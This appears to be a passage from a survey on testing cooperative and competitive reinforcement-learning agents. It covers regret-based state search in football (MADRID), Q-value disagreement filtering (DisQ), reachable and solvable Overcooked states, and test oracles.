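Regret is how much less a policy achieves from a state than the best policy would. Nobody knows the best policy for football, so MADRID substitutes a reference policy:

estimated regret = *V*(reference, TiZero) − *V*(TiZero, TiZero)

*V*(A, B) is the average result for team A when it plays team B from the chosen state. A match counts as 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if nobody does. It ends at the first goal or after 128 timesteps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. In the second term, TiZero controls both teams, and *V* is the average result for the side that the reference policy played in the first term.

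MADRID plays four matches of each kind because the same position can lead to different results. These are invented results for one state:

| Match | Reference policy against TiZero | TiZero against itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores: 1 | No goal: 0 |
| 2 | Scores: 1 | Concedes: −1 |
| 3 | No goal: 0 | No goal: 0 |
| 4 | Scores: 1 | No goal: 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The estimated regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1. The highest possible value is 2, which would mean the reference policy always scores from a position where TiZero always concedes.

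The subtraction gives hopeless positions low regret. If an opposing striker has the ball in front of an empty goal, the reference policy and TiZero both concede, so the regret is 0. Samvelyan (2024) explains in the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that regret is also low when a state is very easy, because both policies succeed. High regret therefore points to states where TiZero did badly and another policy did better.

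The best policy would do at least as well as any reference policy, so the true regret is at least as large as the true difference between the reference policy and TiZero, and it may be much larger. If TiZero and the reference policies all make the same mistake in a state, the estimate is near 0 and the search passes over that state. This is a particular concern here because 48 of the 51 reference policies are earlier versions of TiZero and may make the same mistakes.

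### What the search found

In about 90 per cent of the states that MADRID found, a generally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. Across all the reference policies, the reference team scored against TiZero in roughly 70 per cent of the matches from these states, and most of the other matches ended without a goal. From random positions, the average regret was slightly below 0, as expected if TiZero is usually the better team.

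As reference policies, later versions of TiZero revealed the most severe weaknesses, while the built-in bots did about as well as versions from the middle of training. Even the easy bot was useful, because a reference policy needs to play better than the team only in the state being tested. If an earlier version of TiZero plays better in that state, the team has either lost an ability during training or developed a harmful habit.

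Samvelyan and colleagues watched recordings of the states with the highest regret and described eleven kinds of failure. Several involved more than one player:

- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other side a free kick. The reference policy ran towards the goal and scored.
- A player close to goal shot and was blocked, although a teammate was in a better position. The built-in bots passed.
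- The whole team ran back to defend while the ball was near the opponents' goal, leaving one attacker without support.

Other failures looked more like individual mistakes. Players shot into their own goal, shot while sprinting, or ran back and forth with the ball. A tester can't tell the two kinds apart from the regret alone, because MADRID replaces all ten players at once. To find out whether one player was to blame, the tester would have to replace the players one at a time or watch the match.

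### Why the stored regrets tend to be too high

MADRID keeps the state with the highest estimated regret in each cell. Each estimate comes from only four matches of each kind, so MADRID keeps some states only because chance made their estimates too high.

Suppose that the reference policy and TiZero each score in half of their matches from every state in a cell, and the other matches end without a goal. The true regret is 0 for every state in the cell, but the estimate for any one state has a 14 per cent chance of being 0.5 or more, and a 3.5 per cent chance of being 0.75 or more. If the search tries 20 states in that cell, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one estimate reaches 0.5, and a 51 per cent chance that at least one reaches 0.75. The program will almost certainly store a state that seems to expose a serious weakness, although TiZero plays as well as the reference policy.

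The same caution applies to the most extreme result that Samvelyan and colleagues describe, a state with an estimated regret of 1.75. With four matches of each kind, this estimate means that seven of the eight went as badly for TiZero as possible and the eighth ended without a goal. The state very likely exposes a real weakness, but its true regret is probably below 1.75.

The problem is well known in other uses of MAP-Elites. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slow robot controller that appears to be the fastest because of a sensor glitch and replaces one that really is fast. After that, only an even luckier result can remove it, so the recorded scores become less and less realistic. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) re-evaluated the controllers that MAP-Elites had kept in a simulated walking task and found that they had been kept because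 of luck.

Running every new candidate many times before storing it worked surprisingly badly in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, partly because it excluded unreliable candidates that could have led to better ones. Flageat and colleagues instead use a quarter of the runs to retest candidates already in the grid. Their program takes a candidate out, runs it again, and puts it back in the cell that fits the average of all its results. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, so another can replace the top one if its early results turn out to have been lucky.

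A tester who has a finished grid can play new matches from the stored states and report only the new results. These results have no upward bias because they were not used to choose the states. Samvelyan and colleagues report no such check, so the 90 per cent figure may be somewhat too high.

Luck can't explain everything MADRID found. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a version that used the same kind of grid but drew every new state at random instead of mutating a stored one. That version also kept the highest of many four-match estimates, so luck could inflate its results too, yet its average regret fell behind MADRID's as the search went on. Mutating stored states must therefore have led to states that really were harder for TiZero. The recordings show that the failures happened, but not how often they would recur from the same position.

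### Adding a partner to the search

To use regret for a collaborative agent in Overcooked, a tester could keep the partner the same and replace only the agent under test:

estimated regret = *J*ₛ(reference, partner) − *J*ₛ(agent, partner)

Here *J*ₛ is the pair's average score from state *s*. If the reference policy and the partner average 60 points from a cluttered kitchen, and the agent and the same partner average 20, the estimated regret is 40. If the partner blocks the serving area all game, both pairs score 0 and the regret is 0. Instead of the ball's position, the grid could use features such as the number of objects on the counters and what the agent is holding.

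The tester also has to choose the partner. A tempting shortcut is to find the worst state on average, find the worst partner on average, and put them together. Samvelyan shows why this can fail, using an invented competitive game in which the other player is an opponent. The table gives an agent's regret for each combination of state and opponent:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average |
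|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

State 3 and opponent C have the highest average regrets, but their combination has a regret of only 0.4. The highest regret, 0.6, is for state 1 with opponent A, though neither stands out on its own. The same calculation would apply to partners. An agent may do well in a kitchen with most partners but fail there with one, so the search has to try combinations of states and partners. But a large regret with only one partner may come from incompatible conventions, and the tester would have to rule that out before attributing the regret to the state.

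### DisQ: states where teammates' forecasts disagree

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, which discards most states before playing any matches. MADRID, by comparison, has to play eight short matches to judge a single state.

The method applies to agents trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the total future reward that would follow each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, or Q-value. Teammates trained on a shared reward should have similar highest Q-values. If they don't, at least one estimate is wrong, and Gross and colleagues treat the disagreement as a warning that the agents may act in conflicting ways.

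Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*) be agent *i*'s highest Q-value in state *s*, given what that agent can observe. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

*D*(*s*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*) − *Q*ⱼ(*s*)|, with each pair *i*, *j* counted once

In an example from Gross and colleagues, one agent's highest Q-value is 100 and the other's is 20, so *D*(*s*) is the difference, 80. If a third agent's highest Q-value were 60, *D*(*s*) would be the sum of the pairwise differences, 80 + 40 + 40 = 160.

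A difference of 80 may be huge in one game and ordinary in another, so DisQ sets its threshold separately for each team. It calculates *D* for the starting states of 25 ordinary runs and sets the threshold at the value that 90 per cent of the results fall below. A state whose *D* is above this threshold has what Gross and colleagues call a Q-value gap. About one new state in ten should have a gap, but 25 runs give only a rough threshold, and in practice the proportion was usually between 4 and 25 per cent. DisQ runs the team only from states that have a gap.

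The filter works with any program that proposes starting states. Gross and colleagues tried it with random sampling and with a genetic algorithm that looked for low rewards. In the genetic algorithm, states without a gap got the worst possible rating, so they could not become parents of later states.

### Results in both directions

Gross and colleagues used four games. In Simple Spread, two to six agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the target but can't move, so it has to guide the other agent there. In Coin Collector, agents gather coins together. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals the knight. The researchers trained each team in two ways, either with one network shared by all agents (centralised) or with a separate network for each agent (decentralised).

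A run counted as a failure if its reward was no higher than the cut-off for the worst 5 per cent of random runs by the same team. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5 per cent by definition, or slightly more when many runs tie at the cut-off. Other methods can be compared by how much they raise that rate, but the rate doesn't measure how reliable a team is, because even an excellent team has a worst 5 per cent.

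Each method could consider 1,000 starting states in each of 25 repetitions. The table gives failures and completed runs for three of the 16 combinations of game, team size and training:

| How states were chosen | Speaker Listener, decentralised | Knight Wizard Zombies, decentralised | Simple Spread, three agents, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,250 of 25,000 (5.0%) | 1,481 of 25,000 (5.9%) | 1,250 of 25,000 (5.0%) |
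| Random with DisQ | 491 of 4,310 (11.4%) | 216 of 3,673 (5.9%) | 138 of 4,026 (3.4%) |
| Genetic | 2,691 of 25,000 (10.8%) | 1,589 of 25,000 (6.4%) | 5,166 of 24,987 (20.7%) |
| Genetic with DisQ | 1,008 of 4,444 (22.7%) | 433 of 7,875 (5.5%) | 215 of 3,648 (5.9%) |

In Speaker Listener, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The genetic algorithm alone found failures at twice the rate of random testing, and adding DisQ roughly doubled that rate again. The genetic algorithm without DisQ found the most failures in total because it ran every state it considered. DisQ is therefore most useful when runs are slow or expensive.

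DisQ made no clear difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, and it made the search worse with three centralised agents in Simple Spread. There, random testing found proportionally fewer failures with DisQ than without it, and DisQ cut the genetic algorithm's failure rate from 20.7 to 5.9 per cent. Across all 16 combinations, adding DisQ to random testing clearly raised the failure rate in ten, lowered it in one and made no significant difference in five.

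The average reward could be misleading here too. In centralised Coin Collector, the genetic algorithm with DisQ chose states with a higher average reward than random testing, 27.6 against 21.4. But its failure rate was also higher, at 25 per cent against 8.6 per cent, because the states it chose produced more extreme results, both good and bad.

### When the disagreement appears

DisQ looks only at the starting state. To find out what it misses, Gross and colleagues ran teams from 5,000 random states in two of the games and calculated *D* at every timestep. They then sorted the failures by when a gap first appeared:

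| Game and training | Failures | Gap at the start | Gap only later | No gap at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 261 | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, decentralised | 266 | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Simple Spread, two agents, centralised | 233 | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Simple Spread, two agents, decentralised | 291 | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |

About 10 per cent of all runs begin with a gap because of how DisQ sets the threshold, so a gap at the start is a useful sign of failure only if it is more common than that in failed runs. It was more common in Simple Spread, but in Knight Wizard Zombies failed runs began with a gap about as often as other runs, or less often. Most failures in that game never involved a gap, so checking for one more often wouldn't have found them.

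The rules of Knight Wizard Zombies help explain this. The knight earns most of the reward and the wizard can do little at the start, so how well they cooperate early on hardly affects the result. The agents' starting positions accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the variation in reward, compared with 7 per cent in two-agent Simple Spread. In such a game, a method that selects starting positions has very little variation to exploit.

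In decentralised Simple Spread, 82 per cent of failures had a gap at some point, but most of these gaps appeared only after the start. Checking at every timestep would catch many more failures, but it would also flag 38 per cent of successful runs. Because successes are much more common, only about 12 per cent of flagged runs would be failures. The tester would also have to play the games, which DisQ was designed to avoid.

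The way agents are trained also matters. Centralised agents share a network, so their forecasts differ only because they observe different things. Once play had begun, a gap between forecasts was about as common in their successful runs as in their failures. This probably helps explain the poor result with three centralised agents in Simple Spread, but the timing analysis covered only two agents, so the cause is unconfirmed. This pattern also doesn't explain why DisQ worked well with four and five centralised agents.

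Inaccurate forecasts are another possible cause, because a disagreement between two poor forecasts is a poor guide to what will happen. When Gross and colleagues tested partly trained versions of the two-agent centralised team, DisQ with random sampling often chose states with fewer failures than average. After 10 million training steps, the failure rate in the states it chose was 2.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random testing. After 100 million steps, DisQ's rate was 7.7 per cent.

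Forecasts can also agree closely and both be wrong. In one state that DisQ chose, the two centralised agents forecast a reward of about −40. Their Q-values differed by 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79. The actual reward was −83, so both forecasts were off by about 43, almost ten times the difference between them. DisQ would have skipped the state if the two forecasts had been slightly closer, however wrong both were.

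DisQ also needs a comparable Q-value from every member of the team, which rules out many collaborative agents. The agents that Knott and colleagues trained with PPO choose actions from probabilities, which don't show how much reward an agent expects. Some PPO systems for teams do estimate future reward, but the agents usually share one estimator, so they have no separate estimates to compare. A human partner has no Q-value. DisQ is therefore mainly a tool for developers testing a whole team they trained themselves.

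### Does a low team reward show a coordination failure?

Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one that results from incompatible choices by the agents, not from one agent's inability to play well. Their reward threshold can't tell these apart. As a check, they counted visible signs of poor coordination in 25,000 random runs for each team:

| Sign of poor coordination | Training | Among failures | Among other runs |
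|---|---|---|---|
| Collision in two-agent Simple Spread | Centralised | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Collision in two-agent Simple Spread | Decentralised | 47.6% | 21.7% |
| Listener ends nearest the wrong landmark | Centralised | 98.6% | 64.5% |
| Listener ends nearest the wrong landmark | Decentralised | 99.2% | 64.4% |

Both signs were more common among failures, so low reward and poor coordination are related, partly because collisions directly reduce the reward. More than half the failures in Simple Spread involved no collision, even for the decentralised team. Agents can fail to coordinate without colliding, for example by heading for the same landmark, and they can also fail because one of them moves badly.

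The Speaker Listener figures are harder to interpret. The listener ended nearest the wrong landmark in nearly every failure, but also in almost two-thirds of the other runs. Across all runs, it was wrong about 66 per cent of the time. The standard version of this game has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker and picked one at random would be wrong 67 per cent of the time. If Gross and colleagues used that version, the teams seem to have learned little or no useful communication. A run would then count as a failure mainly when the listener happened to choose a landmark far from the target, and the starting state would not have caused the poor communication.

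This also affects what a Q-value gap means. In the standard version, the speaker observes only which landmark is the target, while the listener can see how far away the landmarks are. When all the landmarks are unusually far away, the listener has reason to predict a lower reward than the speaker does. The gap then reflects a difference in information, and the state may simply be hard. DisQ's best result comes from this game, so that result is good evidence that the filter finds low rewards but weak evidence that it finds coordination failures.

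Combining DisQ with regret could help separate hard states from failures by the team under test. DisQ would choose the states, and a reference team would play from each one. If the reference team also did badly, the tester would have little reason to blame the team under test.

A high team reward doesn't prove good coordination either. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, give the example of a fleet of service robots that completes every request while one robot stands idle. Their program searches for runs in which the agents receive very unequal rewards. It measures equality with Jain's index, where *xᵢ* is agent *i*'s total reward and *N* is the number of agents:

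index = (Σ *xᵢ*)² / (*N* Σ *xᵢ*²)

The index is 1 when all the rewards are equal and 1/*N* when one agent receives everything. Overcooked gives both chefs the same reward, so a tester would have to count something else, such as deliveries. If two chefs deliver five soups, the index is 0.96 when one delivers three and the other two, and 0.5 when one delivers all five. The lower value doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, since the other chef may be doing all the cooking. Like low reward, an uneven split is better used to choose runs for closer inspection than to decide whether the agents failed.

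### Searching for varied failures

DisQ's results count failures without showing how many different kinds there are. A thousand low-reward runs might all come from the same mistake. MADRID spreads its states across the pitch, but the same weakness can still appear in many cells because the grid records the ball's position, not the type of failure.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) present MASTest in *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation*. MASTest searches for varied behaviour, both in individual agents and in the team as a whole. It also changes agents' actions at critical moments to provoke new failures. Ma and colleagues tested it in Coop Navi, the landmark game that the MDPFuzz studies also used, and in the strategy game StarCraft II. In Coop Navi, it found 71 to 300 per cent more failure patterns than the other methods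 they tried, and in StarCraft II it found 50 to 500 per cent more.

Changing an agent's action resembles a partner's mistake, such as putting a dish on the wrong counter. The new state arises through play, whereas MADRID's random placement may create positions that no match would reach. But the changed action may itself cause the failure. If the program makes a robot drive into its teammate, the tester learns nothing from the collision about either robot's policy. To test how the team handles the new state, the tester has to let the agents choose their own actions again and judge what they do from there.

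## Can the state arise in play, and can the task still be done from it?

A search program that places players and objects directly can propose a state that no game would produce, or one from which no team could score. A failure in a state that cannot arise will never affect a player, and a failure in a hopeless state is not the agent's fault. A tester therefore needs to know whether a state is reachable, meaning that some sequence of legal moves from a normal start produces it, and whether it is solvable, meaning that the task can still be completed. In Overcooked, a state is solvable if the team can deliver at least one more soup before time runs out. A state can have either property without the other, and neither is a measure of how often the state would come up with real partners.

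### A kitchen jammed with onions

Suppose that in Cramped Room there is an onion on every counter, the pot is full, and both chefs are holding onions. The soup will finish cooking, but nobody can ever serve it. The rules in CoGrid's *Overcooked* and in the instructions that *ToM2Vec* (2026) gives to a language model block every way out:

- A chef can't put the onion on a counter, because each counter holds one object.
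- The onion can't go in the pot, which holds three ingredients.
- The serving area takes only soup.
- Collecting the soup requires a dish, and a chef needs empty hands to take one.

The state is easy to reach. On CoGrid's map, Cramped Room has nine counters, but four are in the corners, where no chef can face them. The jam therefore takes ten onions, with five on counters, three in the pot and two in the chefs' hands. Two chefs who only fetch onions reach it with 18 uses of "interact", ten to take an onion and eight to put one down.

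Every agent fails from the jam itself, so it is useless as a test. A better test starts one move earlier, when the partner is holding the ninth onion and the agent's hands are empty. The agent can still take a dish, collect the soup and deliver it, which frees the pot for the partner's onion. If it takes another onion from a dispenser instead, the game is lost. This state test has an obvious right answer because the partner has nowhere to put its onion and can affect the outcome only by standing in the way.

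A small rule change would make the jam solvable, such as adding a bin or letting chefs return onions to the dispenser. Solvability also depends on the time left. Soup takes 20 timesteps to cook in the original game, so even a tidy kitchen with an empty pot is unsolvable when 15 timesteps remain.

### States that no game produces

Asymmetric Advantages is a kitchen divided into two halves, with one chef in each. According to *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), either chef can make and deliver soup alone. If a search program puts both chefs in the same half, they can still score, but that state can't arise in play because neither chef can cross the divider.

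Forced Coordination also has two rooms, but there the chef on the left can only pass ingredients and dishes, while the chef on the right cooks and delivers, as *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes. With both chefs on the left and no one near the pots, the state is neither reachable nor solvable. The four combinations are:

| | Solvable | Not solvable |
|---|---|---|
| **Reachable** | Cramped Room with dishes on four counters | Cramped Room jammed with onions |
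| **Not reachable** | Both chefs in one half of Asymmetric Advantages | Both chefs in the left room of Forced Coordination |

Whether a state can be reached depends on where games may start. The original kitchens have fixed starting positions, but the bottom row would be reachable in a version that let both chefs start in the same half.

A tester can prove that a state is reachable by producing a sequence of moves that leads to it, and that it is solvable by producing one successful rollout, for example with a planning program that controls both chefs. A failed rollout doesn't prove that the state is unsolvable, because a better planner might have succeeded. Proving that a state is unreachable or unsolvable takes an exhaustive search or an argument from the rules, such as that no chef can cross the divider.

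Exhaustive search is feasible only in small kitchens. In Cramped Room, the two chefs can occupy the six floor squares in 30 ways and face 16 combinations of directions. Each chef and each of the five counters can hold one of three items or nothing, and the pot has 24 possible conditions, counting each timestep of cooking separately. That makes about 190 million states, which a computer can work through. Each extra counter multiplies the number of states by four, so adding ten counters would multiply it by about a million.

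### How likely is the state with real partners?

The onion jam is reachable, but people may never cause it. Recordings of human games are the most direct evidence of whether they do, but there are few of them. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. A state that arises in 17 per cent of games would still be missing from all 16 about one time in 20 (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A tester can therefore use the recordings to show that a state occurs, but not to rule out one that is missing.

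People also reach different states with an agent than with each other. For example, an agent that hoards onions could make the jam common, so the tester would have to repeat the count with the agent in the game.

### Why a hostile partner is uninformative

One way to look for reachable failures is to let a search program control the partner and reward it when the team does badly. Every state it finds is reachable because the partner makes only legal moves. Knott and colleagues object that such a partner is far too powerful. It can walk to the serving area and stay there, and the team will score nothing, however good the agent is. In Cramped Room, a chef can face the serving area from only one square, so the partner can block every delivery by standing there. Two willing chefs could still deliver a soup from that state, but the agent can't do it with this partner.

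Knott and colleagues add that limiting the partner's behaviour may not solve the problem, since a limited model may not resemble real people. An obvious limit, forbidding any behaviour that a model of human play gives a very low probability, will exclude things people do if the model's probabilities are wrong. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), 58 per cent of the actions in a set of human recordings are "do nothing". A model that waits with that probability at each timestep, independently of what it did before, would give 100 waits in a row a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴, so the limit would forbid them. Yet a person who answers the phone will easily wait that long, and Knott and colleagues include a partner who has stopped playing in their tests.

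### An adversary that only chooses the start

Uesato and colleagues' search for rare failures avoids the blocking problem by giving the adversary much less control. The adversary chooses only the starting conditions, such as the shape of a race track or the pose of a humanoid, from those the simulator would ordinarily generate. It draws a large sample of them and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. It cannot influence chance events during the run.

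This limited adversary still found failures quickly. The median driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 random runs, while the adversary needed about five runs to find a crash. Its tests could also separate good agents from bad ones, unlike a partner blocking the serving area, which leaves every agent with a score of zero. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the adversary, the researchers chose a version more than three times as robust as the one they chose by random testing.

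For a collaborative agent, the equivalent restriction would be to let the adversary choose a starting state and a partner, but not the partner's moves, so that it could no longer win by sabotage. The states would come from actual play, and the partners from a fixed group that all try to deliver soup in their own ways. The adversary might then pair a cluttered kitchen with a slow partner who tends to wait by the pot. If the agent fails, it fails in a situation that could plausibly arise. Knott and colleagues' concern about unrealistic models still applies, because the result depends on the quality of the group of partners.

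The prediction step might work less well in Overcooked. The final humanoid agents failed so rarely that Uesato and colleagues had to train the predictor on earlier, weaker versions, assuming that these failed in related ways. That assumption is plausible for a humanoid losing its balance. But an Overcooked agent early in self-play fails because it hasn't learned to make soup, while a fully trained one may fail because it has never seen a dish on a counter. A predictor trained on the early failures might not predict the later ones.

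### Generating kitchens that can be solved

Another approach is to change the kitchen and let unusual states arise through play. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, generate kitchens that look like human designs, allow the task to be completed and call for different kinds of coordination. Their program works as follows:

1. Train a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to produce new examples resembling the ones it was trained on. The examples are 77 kitchens based on levels of the commercial games, plus their mirror images. The trained network turns a list of 32 numbers into a kitchen.
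2. Repair the kitchen with as few changes as possible so that it meets a set of constraints.
3. Simulate a robot and a human model in the kitchen. They have 100 timesteps to deliver two soups.
4. Measure how they coordinated, for example how evenly they shared the work or how long they got stuck, and file the kitchen in a grid according to those measures. Keep the best-scoring kitchen in each cell.
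5. Adjust the 32 numbers towards parts of the grid that are still poorly filled, and repeat. The search uses CMA-ME, a refined version of MAP-Elites.

The repair step is necessary because the network often produces kitchens with no pot or with a serving area that nobody can reach. The constraints require one human, one robot, and one or two each of pots, serving areas, onion dispensers and dish dispensers. To make sure players can reach everything, the repair program treats the human's starting square as a source that must send one unit of flow to each of these objects, to every floor square and to the robot. Flow can cross floor squares and enter an object, but can't pass through it. If a row of counters cuts off the pot, no flow reaches it, and the program has to move something. The penalty is 1 for moving an object one square and 20 for deleting it, so the program usually moves objects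 instead of deleting them.

Constraints alone don't make a kitchen realistic. When Fontaine and colleagues filled kitchens with random tiles and then repaired them, the results were solvable but cluttered and unlike anything a designer would make. The neural network makes the kitchens resemble a designer's, and it also produces much of their variety. In one comparison, drawing the 32 numbers at random filled 563 cells of the grid in 10,000 tries, and CMA-ME filled 624. The kitchens that random drawing missed tended to be extreme, with long corridors and dead ends.

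Fontaine and colleagues acknowledge an exception to the guarantee. The constraints assume that if the human can reach the robot, the robot can reach whatever the human can. That assumption fails when the whole floor is a single line of squares, because the chefs can't pass each other. The guarantee also covers only the start of the game. Cramped Room would satisfy the constraints, but two chefs can still jam it with onions during play.

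### Failures in the generated kitchens

Fontaine and colleagues also looked for edge cases by searching for kitchens where the team did badly. Searching for low scores alone would favour kitchens with the pot far from everything else, so they compared two robots, one that had to guess the human's job from the human's movements and one that was told it. They searched for kitchens where the guessing robot's team did much worse than the informed robot's, so that distance alone could not explain the difference.

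In one of these kitchens, the simulated human picks up an onion in the same timestep that the robot puts the third onion in the pot. With nowhere to cook its onion, the human walks to the pot and waits there, blocking the robot. The state is reachable, since the two players produced it in play, and putting the onion on a counter would resolve it. The fault is in the human model, whose designers hadn't planned for an onion it couldn't use, though a tester who looked only at the score would have blamed the robot.

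In another kitchen, the two got stuck in a narrow corridor and made random moves to free themselves. The human happened to step back towards the onion dispenser. The robot inferred that the human wanted an onion, so it didn't back up to let the human out. This time the robot's reasoning was at fault, because it treated a random step as evidence of a plan.

### Do the differences appear with people?

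Fontaine and colleagues then asked 27 people to play with the guessing robot in 12 of the generated kitchens. In simulation, three of these kitchens had led to an even division of work, three to an uneven one, three to smooth teamwork and three to poor teamwork. Each person played all 12 in random order.

| Measure | Expected difference | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the players in onions handled | Larger in "uneven" kitchens | Larger (p < 0.001) |
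| Gap in soups delivered | Larger in "uneven" kitchens | Larger (p = 0.01) |
| Gap in dishes handled | Larger in "uneven" kitchens | No significant difference |
| Share of time when both players were active | Higher in "smooth" kitchens | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Time spent stuck | Lower in "smooth" kitchens | No significant difference |

The robot used the same algorithm throughout, so the kitchens caused the differences. In the last row, which matters most for edge cases, the simulated pair got stuck in the corridors, but people quickly gave way to the robot. The deadlocks were reachable and solvable, but much rarer with real partners than in simulation.

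An earlier check had not revealed this. Fontaine and colleagues made the simulated human act at random in 10 per cent of timesteps and compared each kitchen's results with its original place in the grid. The correlation for time spent stuck was still 0.76, higher than for most of the other measures. Random mistakes evidently don't represent how people notice a blockage and step aside. A tester who wants to know how often a deadlock will occur needs human players, or at least a model that can give way on purpose.

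### Solvable kitchens for training

Jha and colleagues needed far more kitchens because they trained agents across them, and they used a simpler method. Their generator keeps only the walls of one of the five original kitchens. It places one onion dispenser, one dish dispenser, one pot and one serving area on walls that a chef can reach, then adds a second set. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, it always puts the chefs in separate halves, because two chefs in the same half might be unable to reach something they need. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens.

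Jha and colleagues describe these kitchens as solvable, but the published procedure doesn't fully ensure that. In Forced Coordination, the new dispensers could take up all the counters between the two rooms. If both pots were on the outer walls of one room and both serving areas were on the outer walls of the other, the chefs couldn't pass a soup between the rooms. Checking that a chef can reach each object is not enough when the chefs also have to pass things to each other.

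In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) deliberately do not check whether kitchens are solvable, and expect the training method to avoid bad ones. About a quarter of their randomly generated kitchens were unsolvable. Including these would greatly inflate an agent's failure rate. If an agent failed in 30 per cent of all kitchens, 25 of those percentage points would come from unsolvable ones. The agent would have failed in only 5 of every 75 solvable kitchens, or about 7 per cent.

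Ruhdorfer and colleagues also criticize Jha and colleagues for building every training kitchen from the walls of the five test kitchens. They retrained the agents and tested them in 32 other layouts, where the average score was 0.46 points, or less than one soup per 40 games. The generator's kitchens cover a narrow range of floor plans, even though they may be numerous and mostly solvable.

### Recorded play, edited states and generated layouts

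Testers can take starting states from recordings, edit them directly or generate new kitchens. Each source answers different questions:

| Source | Is the state reachable? | Is it solvable? | What the source misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded play | Yes, under the same rules and starting positions | Not always, since a recorded game may already be jammed | Rare states, and states that arise only with the agent under test |
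| Edited states | Only if the tester checks | Only if the tester checks | How often the state arises |
| Generated layouts | Yes at the start, and later if the players get there by legal moves | At the start, if the generator enforces it | Unusual moments in the kitchen that people will actually use |

Recorded human play is the safest source of states because every state in it has already occurred, but few of them are unusual. States stored from cross-play are also reachable, although they reflect the habits of agents instead of people. Testers can make edited states as strange as they like, and MADRID's football positions show how useful such states can be, but some may be impossible to reach in play.

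Generated layouts test whether an agent can work in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is a different ability from handling unusual states in a familiar one. Jha and colleagues found that agents trained in a single kitchen with two established methods scored zero in each of 100 generated kitchens. Those agents may still cope with a stray dish in their own kitchen, and agents that handle new layouts may not have practised with crowded counters.

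A tester can combine the strengths of recordings and edits by changing a recorded state through legal moves. The program takes control of the partner for a few timesteps and might, for example, have it fetch a dish and leave it on a counter. The resulting state is reachable because legal moves produced it, and a planner can then try to deliver a soup from it to confirm that it is solvable. The number of added moves roughly indicates how far the state is from ordinary play. Misplacing one dish takes only a few moves, while the onion jam would usually take a long series of moves that don't help the task.

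## How can a test judge behaviour when the right response is not obvious?

Once a tester has a state that can arise in play and from which the team can still score, they need a way to judge whether the agent handled it well. Software testers call this a test oracle. The oracle for a program that adds two numbers is the correct sum, but for many other programs nobody knows the correct output in advance. This is called the oracle problem. Knott and colleagues largely avoided it by keeping only states with an obvious right response, but two chefs often have several sensible ways to divide the work.

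### Accepting more than one response

Suppose the pot in Cramped Room holds two onions and both chefs are empty-handed. The team needs another onion and a dish, and the agent could reasonably fetch either. For states like this, Knott and colleagues suggest that the test accept any response on a short list.

If a test accepts too many behaviours, a useless agent can pass. For example, a test might require the agent to "pick up an onion or a dish within 20 timesteps". In each timestep, an agent that starts facing the dish dispenser and acts at random has one chance in six of taking a dish, two in six of staying as it is (by waiting or walking into the dispenser), and three in six of turning or walking away. Its chance of taking a dish before it first turns or walks away is therefore 1/(1 + 3), or one in four, and it may get more chances later. An agent that endlessly picks up and puts down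 the same dish would pass every time.

A stricter condition depends on what the agent has achieved when time runs out. The table compares three possible conditions for four invented agents:

| What the agent does | Picks up an onion or a dish | Has added an onion, or is holding a dish, at the time limit | Pair has done both jobs, whichever one the partner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the job the partner leaves | Pass | Pass | Pass |
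| Always fetches a dish and keeps it | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Picks up and puts down a dish | Pass | Depends on the timestep | Fail |
| Picks up an onion and stands still | Pass | Fail | Fail |

For the last column, the designer runs the test twice, once with a partner who adds an onion and once with a partner who fetches a dish and holds it. This catches the agent that always fetches a dish, but it is a partner test. The middle condition suits a state test but reveals little about teamwork. In either case, the designer should also run a random agent for comparison.

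The designer also has to decide which responses belong on the list. Trained agents can reveal some that a person would overlook, since Zhang and colleagues found that even agents trained by the same method may act differently in the same state. But agents can also learn bad habits, so the designer shouldn't accept a response just because several agents choose it.

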